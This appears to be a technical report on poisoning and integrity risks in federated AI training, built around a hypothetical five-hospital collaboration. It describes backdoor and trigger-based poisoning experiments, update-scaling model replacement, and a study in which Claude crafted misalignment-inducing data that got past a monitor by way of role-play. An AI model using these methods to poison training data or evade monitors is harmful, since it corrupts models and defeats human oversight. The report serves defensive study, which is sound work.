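# Data integrity and security in decentralised and cross-border AI deployments

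## Who holds the data, who runs the computation, and what can go wrong

A machine-learning model is a large collection of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. In the early years of machine learning, a single organisation usually gathered the examples, ran the computers and kept the finished model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how that work has since been divided, so that most current systems draw on several organisations for data, models or computing power. A deployment is decentralised when no one party holds all the data and runs all the computation. It is also cross-border when the parties are subject to different countries' laws.

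Dividing the work is attractive where the law or a contract forbids pooling records, but it makes each party depend on data it cannot inspect and machines it does not control. Someone may corrupt the data or read it without authorisation, and the other parties may never find out. How serious this is depends on which data go where.

### Training data, inference data, weights and gradients

Training data are the examples from which a computer builds a model. For a diagnostic model, they might be chest X-rays with doctors' diagnoses. The numbers inside the model are its weights, and even a small network for recognising handwritten digits can have 200,000 of them. At each step of training, the computer measures the loss, which is how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. It then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these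 rates of change is the gradient, which the computer uses to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Inference is the use of a trained model on a new case. Inference data include the prompt, which is what the user sends, and any documents the software retrieves and attaches to it, such as a patient's earlier reports. They also include intermediate results, the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. If the layers are split across several machines, these results pass between machines.

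Gradients and intermediate results can contain traces of somebody's records, because they are calculated from those records, even though they look like meaningless numbers.

### Four ways of dividing the work

Institutions that cannot pool their records can still train a model together, usually through federated learning, in which data holders keep their raw data and exchange only updates. An update is the change to the model's weights that a participant computes on its own data, expressed as a gradient or a difference in weights. An aggregator, normally a server, combines the updates into one new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for training on people's phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) later called that setting "cross-device" and the one with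 a few organisations "cross-silo".

Institutions seldom choose decentralised training over pooling their data for the sake of accuracy. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 160 articles in which pooled training outperformed decentralised training in 78% of comparisons on measures such as accuracy. Where both models were good enough for clinical use, the median gap was small, at 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. But pooling is often not an option, and the alternative is then a model that one institution trains alone. Where such local models fell short of clinical use, decentralised training brought median gains of 7.6 to 27 points.

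Working examples across borders are still few. Garcia-Dias and colleagues linked one site in the United Kingdom with one in Thailand, using synthetic X-rays. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform its team installed at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but its accuracy results come from a simulated federation of 25 blood-donation centres. The paper reports that only about 5% of studies of federated learning in healthcare involve a real deployment. Among larger efforts, the tumour-imaging project FeTS trained across 71 sites, and ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* (2026) reports trials with real clinical data at seven hospitals.

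In open training over the internet, volunteers or people hoping for payment lend their computers to a shared training run. Participants need not know one another, and the organiser may not know who they are. They mostly contribute computation rather than private data, so leakage matters less than whether the work they return is genuine. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, observe that these projects have largely aimed to show that decentralised training is feasible. Rigorous cost comparisons with centralised training are still lacking.

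Most people encounter a third arrangement, inference on another party's machines. A user sends a prompt to a company (the host), which runs the model on its computers and returns an answer. Ordinarily, the host can read the prompt, and the user must trust the host's claim about which model produced the answer. Allen and colleagues note that some organisations have been suspected of running a different program from the one they claimed.

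Parties can also build on each other's products without working together. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One firm trains a language model, and a second adapts it using records from two unrelated hospitals. Hopkins and colleagues draw this supply chain of datasets and models as a graph, with an arrow from each component to whatever is made from it. A developer usually knows its direct suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers, so it may not notice that the same dataset has entered its product by two routes. And if a supplier changes a model, developers further down the chain may be unable to undo the effect.

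### Five hospitals and one round of training

We use one invented example throughout. Five hospitals, A to E, in five different countries want a model that takes a chest X-ray and the referring doctor's note and suggests diagnoses. None of them will share its patient records with the others. They start by downloading a published model, which puts them at the end of a supply chain that may include volunteers who trained the model over the internet. They train it further by federated learning, with an aggregator on a rented server. Hospitals without suitable hardware then run the finished model on a cloud company's machines abroad, so patient data still cross a border.

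The standard rule for combining the hospitals' work is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. In each round the aggregator sends out the current model, every participant trains it for a while on its own records and returns the result, and the aggregator takes an average in which participants with more records count for more:

new model = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × modelₖ

Here k runs over the participants, nₖ is the number of records that participant k holds, n is the total number of records, and modelₖ is the weights that participant k returns. Because every participant started the round from the same model, the aggregator gets the same result if it averages the updates and adds that average to the old model.

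Suppose the model had just one weight, with the value 3.0, and each hospital held 1,000 records. Then nₖ / n is 1,000 / 5,000, or 0.2, for all of them. After local training the hospitals send these updates:

| Hospital | Update | Share (nₖ / n) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
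| Average | | | 1.00 |

The weight rises by 1.0, from 3.0 to 4.0, and the next round starts from 4.0. A real model has millions of weights, and the aggregator does the same sum for each. Letting participants take many training steps before they report reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a single step per round.

The common starting point is essential. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, they got a bad model, but when the two had started from the same weights, the average was better than either. So in every round each hospital has to accept the model that the aggregator sends. The aggregator has to accept the record counts that the hospitals report, since it cannot see the records. If E reported 6,000 records instead of 1,000, its share would rise from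 0.2 to 0.6 and the average update would fall from 1.0 to 0.9.

The aggregator does not have to be a single server. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya, 2025) compares a central server with layers of regional aggregators and with peer-to-peer networks, in which participants combine the updates among themselves. A peer-to-peer network has no single point of failure, but the number of messages can grow with the square of the number of participants. Five hospitals would have to maintain ten links instead of five, which is manageable. Garcia-Dias and colleagues nevertheless chose a central hub for their two sites because it gave them one place to record and audit each site's approvals.

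### Security and dependability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of three properties the hospitals could lose. Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information, integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and availability is readiness for correct service. The paper defines security as the combination of all three.

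Dependability is a wider notion, the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. It includes availability and integrity, and adds reliability (the service continues to be correct), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings) and ease of modification and repair. Avižienis and colleagues also give a more practical test, that a dependable system avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody then has to decide what is acceptable, and for the hospitals the limit on tumours the model misses would differ from the limit on hours without service.

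Data integrity, which is narrower than the integrity of a whole system, means that data are what their source supplied and that nobody has altered, replaced or fabricated them. It does not mean that the data are true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report, where software can guarantee that the report came from a particular website but not that it is raining. Similarly, if a doctor at hospital B enters a wrong diagnosis in good faith, the error can pass through the whole system without any loss of data integrity. Allen and colleagues also distinguish computational integrity, the assurance that a program produced the output attributed to it.

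All of these properties can fail without an attacker. During the development of FLIP, the platform of Garcia-Dias and colleagues, a faulty preparation step fed a model sideways radiographs. Every performance figure dropped, but no error message appeared. Bad Wi-Fi can be enough to reduce availability. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) trained a model across three German university hospitals on public datasets, and one site's connection at times fell to 30 megabits per second. Every round has to wait for the slowest participant, so the slow connection delayed the other hospitals too.

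### Curious parties and Byzantine ones

Designers of defences begin by stating what they suppose each party might do. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it sees. A Byzantine party may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction. (Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for failures that look different to different users, as when a broken aggregator sends each hospital a different model.)

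Almost anyone in the hospitals' system could play either role:

- A participant may study each new model for traces of the other hospitals' patients, or it may send false updates, which is one form of poisoning.
- An aggregator may average correctly while it inspects every update that arrives. A malicious one, in the account that *PRoVeFL* (2026) gives, can drop or alter updates, or send back a wrong model.
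- A host may keep and read the prompts. It may also run a cheaper model than the one its customers asked for.
- A data supplier sees less of what its customers do, so it has fewer chances to be curious, but it can deliver a dataset or model that somebody has tampered with.
- A government is usually not part of the protocol. It may compel any of the others to disclose what they hold, under laws that differ between countries, and Avižienis and colleagues list agents of hostile governments among the intruders who may alter or halt a service.

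*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds ordinary users of the finished model and outsiders who intercept messages. Parties may also collude.

Researchers disagree about which of these assumptions to make, and the choice matters because a defence only works against the behaviour its designers allowed for. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a curious server and honest participants, on the grounds that organisations under privacy regulation have little incentive to misbehave. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that the server is completely trustworthy and some participants are curious. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which is about banks and hospitals, allows for both a curious server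 and Byzantine participants.

The last of these looks the most sensible for the five hospitals. Regulation may well deter a hospital from cheating, but it does nothing about a software fault or an intruder who has taken over one of the hospital's computers, and the other hospitals cannot easily tell cheating, faults and intrusions apart. Assuming that only hospitals can take part is also optimistic. Zhang and colleagues report that 87 of the 89 healthcare methods they had reviewed earlier had no means of authenticating the participating machines.

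Zhang and colleagues consider a participant that fits neither description. Its credentials are valid and its updates are genuine, but its ethics approval has expired. Every computation it now performs on patient records is unauthorised, even though no record has moved.

### Why keeping the records at home is not enough

Even if all five hospitals keep their X-rays on site throughout training, the integrity of the data is not guaranteed. The aggregator receives updates, not records, so it cannot check whether E's diagnoses are correct or its scans are the right way up. E's update of 0.8 might reflect sound training, a bug or deliberate poisoning. It might also simply reflect the patients E treats, since hospitals that serve different populations will send different updates even when nothing is wrong. Local storage makes checking harder because an organisation with pooled records could at least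 inspect them.

Confidentiality is also at risk. McMahan and colleagues argued correctly that an update never contains more information than the data behind it and generally contains much less, but it can still reveal private data. In their own example, a simple text model takes word counts as its input. Its gradient is non-zero only for words that occur in the text, so it reveals which words a user has typed. If a hospital trained such a model on a single patient's referral note, the update would reveal which words the note contained. Larger models and larger batches make recovery harder, but gradient inversion can still reconstruct training data from updates. *No More Guessing* (2026) studies an aggregator that alters the model it sends out in order to reconstruct this data, relying on participants to apply the model without checking it.

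As well as updates, FLIP releases counts of matching patients, performance scores and logs. A count of one for a rare disease at a small hospital discloses something about a person, so such platforms withhold counts below a minimum size.

Messages sent to the hospitals may be even more dangerous. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a security advisory of August 2026 about the federated client of MONAI, a medical-imaging toolkit that six federated learning systems can run. The client did not restrict which code a configuration could load, so an attacker who had compromised the aggregation server could run code on a hospital's machine. That code could presumably read any records the client can, so the attacker would have little need for gradient inversion.

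All of this concerns training. When a hospital later uses the model on the cloud company's machines, it sends the actual X-ray and note.

### Where data cross a boundary

The table follows the hospitals' data from the first download to the model's daily use. The backdoor in the first row is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

| Crossing | What crosses | What someone could learn | What else could go wrong |
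|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier to hospitals | Datasets, starting model, software | Personal records that the supplier had no right to share | Wrong labels, a backdoor, a later change by the supplier |
| Hospital to aggregator | Updates, record counts, scores, logs | Training data, through gradient inversion; single patients, through small counts | Poisoning, faulty local data, a false record count, a slow or absent site |
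| Aggregator to hospitals | New model, training instructions | Traces of other hospitals' patients; local records, if the instructions carry hostile code | Missing or altered updates, a different model for each hospital, an outage that stops training |
| Hospital to host | X-rays, notes, retrieved documents | The patient's data, in full | Altered documents, a lost connection |
| One host's machine to another's | Intermediate results | Parts of the original input | Wrong numbers that every later layer builds on |
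| Host to hospital | Suggested diagnoses | The patient's condition | An answer from a substitute model, an altered or late answer |
| Finished model to outside users | Weights, or answers to queries | Facts about patients in the training data | Altered or outdated copies that stay in use |
| Any party to a government | Records, updates, prompts, logs | Whatever the party holds in readable form | An order to suspend the service |

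## Poisoned training data and records of where data came from

Before the five hospitals train anything together, they download a published model. People they don't know chose the text and images it was trained on, and one of them may have wanted the model to misbehave. An attacker can poison a model through its training data without access to the model or the computers that train it. The attacker only has to get suitable documents into the data and keep them there until training starts.

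### From a web page to a training run

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of files, so their contents can change after the list is published. For example, a list might include a web page that shows a chest X-ray with a caption naming the diagnosis. The page's owner can change either at any time. If the site's registration lapses, anyone can buy the address and put up a different picture, which the next person to use the list will download. In joint guidance on AI data security, six security bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand call this split-view poisoning (NSA, CISA and partner agencies, 2025). They estimate that buying enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one image collection, COYO-700M.

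Someone who knows when data will be collected can also interfere with it. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its articles twice a month, at known times. A false edit made shortly before the snapshot gets into the published copy even if a volunteer corrects the live page an hour later. The agencies call this frontrunning, and cite an estimate that attackers could use it to poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Collection can also go wrong without an attacker. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a changed routing rule or retry setting in the collecting software can alter a dataset even if nobody has touched the sources.

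Then a doctor, a contractor's employee or another model labels the X-ray or checks its existing label, and any of them can attach the wrong diagnosis. Filtering software removes duplicates and suspicious items, so whoever sets its rules decides what is left out of training. The remaining files go into storage, perhaps for months, where an insider or intruder with write access can replace them. Finally, the training software reads the files, and a fault or backdoor in that software can change the data after it has passed every earlier check.

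A very large number of people write this software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 widely used open-source projects for building and running AI systems. These projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, which rises to 11,508 packages when the dependencies of those dependencies are included. Together they contain about 392 million lines of code, which is more than any hospital, or most AI companies, could review.

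### How few documents are enough

Until recently, researchers usually described the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack required poisoning 0.1%, large models would be fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge collection is still a lot of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

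The researchers trained language models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

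A poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and ended in random tokens. The intended backdoor was equally simple: the model should write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the text that the models wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

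perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that a model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Souly and colleagues counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

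A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. Dividing that by the size of each training set gives the poisoned share:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half data | 6 billion | 0.0070% | 14,000 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
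| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00030% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The poisoned share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the second row to the last, yet the attack works about equally well, possibly because ordinary documents never contain the trigger and so provide no evidence against what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution.

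Two further experiments by Souly and colleagues gave similar results. In the first, they resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, which is also what the hospitals do.) Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

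The experiments taught models easy behaviours, producing gibberish and switching language, and do not show whether a subtler one, such as missing tumours in certain patients, would need more poisoned documents. The largest model tested is small by current standards. The backdoors from initial training also did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the German experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors persisted in larger models, but the researchers in that work had inserted them during fine-tuning.

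The number of poisoned examples needed does not stay constant for every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different attack that makes a model favour one subject when a prompt mentions another. Using 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as using 4,000 and 6,000. Both mixes were 40% poisoned, and the paper concludes that this percentage mattered rather than the number of poisoned examples.

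Still, where the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, taking data from many organisations is riskier. Suppose 100 suppliers contribute equally to the 260 billion tokens. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the total through one supplier, that would take about 155,000 documents of average length, or a tenth of everything the supplier delivers, and somebody might notice. If 250 documents are enough, the attack can work by corrupting only about one in 6,200 of that supplier's documents, even if the other 99 suppliers are honest.

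Adding suppliers increases the risk that at least one is compromised. If each supplier had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, that risk would be about 5% with five suppliers and 63% with 100. The 1% is invented, but the risk would still rise with the number of suppliers if the figure were higher or lower.

### Screening and diluting the poison

Developers can inspect data for signs of poisoning before training. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend using software to detect statistical anomalies, along with filtering and regular quality checks. This screening will catch careless attacks, and would probably have caught documents that end in hundreds of random tokens.

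Filtering works less well against an attacker who can practise against the filter. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write training examples that would make a small test model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers did not want. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could test its attempts against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, and a real supplier may not get unlimited tries at a buyer's filter. But a buyer who publishes the filter, or tells suppliers exactly which documents failed, makes it easier for them to practise getting past it.

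Even honest and careful screening can pass data that later cause harm, because the harm may depend on what else is in the training set. The agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues' results suggest this is unreliable, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it makes the problem worse.

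In the main experiment, the researchers instructed one copy of a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers in prompts from a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new copy trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it did not. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

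Lists of numbers can carry a preference for German from the model that writes them to a model that learns from them if both start from the same weights, because the numbers contain faint statistical traces of the first model's habits. The effect of clean data does not depend on this kind of transfer. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then gave it 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

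Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. The task and the trigger always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour, and it mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour. That leaves the trigger. A simplified statistical model puts this into a formula for L, the fraction of the unwanted trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

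L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, q is 1 and L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 0.03.

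The formula fits the general shape of the results, but it cannot explain why one of the two language models learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The experiments covered only small models and fine-tuning.

This result is more worrying for the hospitals than its artificial set-up suggests, because each hospital's referral notes have their own letterhead and stock phrases, which could act as a trigger that the other hospitals' notes lack. Checking B's notes alone might reveal nothing, and under federated learning nobody holds the combined notes to inspect them. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source before mixing data, though they have not tested this. The hospitals could do it locally without sharing records, and it would be sensible for privacy anyway.

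### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

Since screening is unreliable, it becomes more important to know where data came from and whether anyone has changed them since. The agencies' guidance relies on standard cryptographic tools for this. If a supplier sends the hospitals a set of labelled X-rays, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The supplier puts each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
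2. The supplier lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list.
3. A certificate authority, an organisation that both sides trust, confirms that the public key belongs to the supplier.
4. Each hospital recomputes the hashes of the files it receives and discards any that do not match.
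5. If hospital A crops a scan or corrects a label, it keeps the original, stores the result as a new entry, describes the change and signs it. The entries form the provenance record. The agencies want this record to be append-only, so that nobody can quietly rewrite its history.
6. Before a training run, A checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

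The agencies also recommend signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, which is reasonable for medical data that may stay in use for decades.

If all the checks pass, A knows that the files are the ones the supplier signed, and that nobody without the supplier's key has changed them. It does not know whether the diagnoses were right or whether the data were harmless when the supplier signed them. A hash of a poisoned file protects the poison from alteration just as well as it protects anything else. What these tools can catch therefore depends on when the tampering happens:

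| What happens | Do the checks expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone buys a lapsed web address and swaps the picture | Yes, if the dataset's curator published a hash of the original |
| Someone edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | No, because the hash covers the edited text |
| A labeller enters false diagnoses | No, but a signed entry shows whose other labels to recheck |
| An intruder replaces a scan in storage | Yes, at the next check |
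| An intruder takes over the supplier's signing system | No, because the signature is valid |

Web crawls are more difficult to check because there is no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting a crawled item, such as a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. This makes an attacker's work harder, but it would also discard rare material, which is often the most important training data for a medical model.

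The scenario in the last row of the table has happened to a software supplier. Early in 2026, attackers exploited a compromised component in the automated system that builds LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting applications to language models. They published a version with a backdoor that stole cloud passwords and other access keys. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, a compromised build system can produce malicious software with valid signatures, because the software did come from the legitimate system. In this account, the attackers did not poison any dataset, but stolen cloud credentials may well give access to the storage where training data are kept.

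Provenance records are also useful after something has gone wrong. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and many later models. Nobody could list all the models trained on it or built from those models. If every developer had recorded its datasets and parent models, a search of the records would have found them.

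### When someone compresses a signed model

Model developers can sign weights in the same way as data, but hospitals often run a different file from the one the developer signed. Full weights take up a lot of memory, so people quantise them, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. Quantising, usually done by a third party, produces a file with a different hash, so the original signature does not cover it.

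The third party could sign the compressed file too, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the new signature would prove who made the file but not that it is a faithful version of the developer's weights. Someone who added a backdoor during compression could also produce a valid signature. To check the file, a buyer has to repeat the compression from the developer's signed weights and see whether the hashes match.

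This kind of check works well for ordinary software. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, come out identical when rebuilt in continuous tests. The check works much less well for compressed models. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded collections on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, none included all the information needed to repeat the compression. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only a record of the software version and settings was missing.

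Those settings matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. It gets 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.10 if it rounds after multiplying, but 1.69 − 1.6 = 0.090 if it rounds only at the end. Processors and compilers differ in which method they use by default, and a tiny difference in the result can make the compression program choose a different scale for a whole block of weights. Two honest people can therefore compress the same model and get different files, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

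The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four collections. They reproduced one using only what the publisher's description page disclosed, and seven, on one common type of processor, when they also supplied the rounding setting and the number format used for each part of the model. Fixing the rounding setting had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested. The publisher would also have to supply the exact calibration file, which the program uses to identify the weights that matter most. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, slight differences in it changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in the compressed model.

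Liu and Tsai found that a carefully aimed edit can pass a check that tolerates small differences, so they recommend that buyers insist on an exact match. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the weights during compression, and if the original weights were malicious, the compressed copy will be too.

### What a buyer can learn about weights trained abroad

A company in another country might have trained the model the hospitals downloaded, and they may want to know what data it used. They can learn very little about this from the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus note that people can infer what a program does by reading its source code, but cannot do the same with learned weights. Repeating the training would not confirm which data the developer used either, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. If the developer did not keep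 a record of the data, nobody can reconstruct one afterwards.

Testing helps with ordinary faults, but it can easily miss a backdoor. Souly and colleagues ran one of their poisoned models through standard benchmarks, and no score moved by more than one percentage point. Unless the hospitals' tests happened to include the trigger, the model would look normal.

Buyers must then rely on the developer's word. NSA, CISA and partner agencies advise them to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model or dataset is free from known compromised data. A developer who has overlooked 250 poisoned documents can sign this in good faith, because the certificate covers only known problems. A dishonest developer can sign it too, and a hospital abroad will rarely be able to inspect the storage or interview the labellers. Better evidence would be a signed list of sources with collection dates, a description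 of the filters with test results, and the names and hashes of any parent models. The hospitals could verify some of this, such as whether the parent model's hash matches a published file, but would have to take the rest on trust.

The hospitals should in any case keep the exact files they downloaded, with the hashes and signatures. If a dataset or parent model later turns out to be poisoned, they can identify which of their own models were built from it, and they will still have an earlier version to return to.

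## Participants who corrupt a jointly trained model

Signatures and provenance records protect the files that the hospitals download. Once joint training starts, the hospitals also depend on one another's updates, and nobody outside a hospital can see how it computed its own. An intruder who takes over the training computer at hospital E can send the aggregator any numbers they choose.

### What control of an update adds

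Someone who can only insert false records into E's data has limited influence. E's software trains on those records as usual and produces an update of ordinary size, which the aggregator averages with four honest ones. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that averaging cancels most of a backdoor planted this way, and that the joint model quickly loses the rest.

An attacker who controls the update itself can enlarge it to offset the averaging. With five equal shares, the aggregator divides E's update by five, so an update five times as large has its full effect. Late in training, when the honest updates are small, this makes the joint model almost identical to the one the attacker wanted. The paper calls this model replacement, and it can work in a single round. The attacker can also choose when to attack, because E receives the current joint model at the start of every round.

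It is less clear how often model replacement would work in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds. Large language models also seem to cope poorly with exaggerated updates. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) only doubled the malicious updates, yet the joint model collapsed and repeatedly wrote "2024 2024".

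A collapse like that would ruin the model for everyone, which may be all that some attackers want. They can cause it by sending very large updates or by reversing the sign of honest ones. The hospitals would notice the drop in accuracy and could return to an earlier version, even if they never found out who was responsible. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, so the hospitals would get no such warning.

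### Rules that limit one participant's influence

Federated averaging offers no protection against even crude sabotage. Suppose a model weight is 3.0, hospitals A to D send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an intruder at hospital E sends 20. The average update is 24.2 / 5 = 4.84, so the weight rises to 7.84. Without the intruder's update, it would have risen to about 4.

Giving the hospitals different weights would not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant. The honest updates add up to 4.2, so an attacker who knows this can bring the average to −1 by sending −9.2. With different weights, the attacker would only have to send a different number.

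Robust aggregation rules therefore replace the average with something that one extreme value cannot move far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately:

uₖ = median(x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₙₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is participant i's update to weight k, and uₖ is the combined update. The middle value of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 20 is 1.1. The result stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever E sends. The rule works only if fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine.

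The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

uₖ = (1 / ((1 − 2β) × n)) × Σ (the remaining xᵢₖ)

With five hospitals and β = 0.2, the aggregator drops 0.9 and 20 and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which again gives 1.1. The fraction β must be at least the share of Byzantine participants, and that share must be below half. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines both rules this way and recommends them as simple and fast when a model has few weights.

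Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a whole and selects the one that lies closest to its neighbours. Each update gets a score:

score(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 other updates closest to xᵢ

Here f is the number of Byzantine participants the designers allow for, and ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two updates. The aggregator uses only the update with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score covers the two nearest updates. B and C score 0.02, A and D score 0.05, and E scores about 711, so the result is 1.0 or 1.1, depending on how the aggregator breaks the tie. Krum requires n − 2f > 2, so five hospitals can allow for one Byzantine participant but not two.

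Norm clipping keeps every participant in the average but shortens any update that is longer than a limit C:

clip(x; C) = x × min(1, C / ‖x‖)

If C is 1.5, the aggregator shortens E's 20 to 1.5, and the average is 5.7 / 5 = 1.14. Clipping doesn't require an assumption about the share of Byzantine participants, but each one can still push the average in the wrong direction. If E sent −20, the aggregator would shorten it to −1.5, and the average would be 0.54. Clipping makes model replacement in one round much harder, but it does not stop an attacker who pushes the average slightly in every round.

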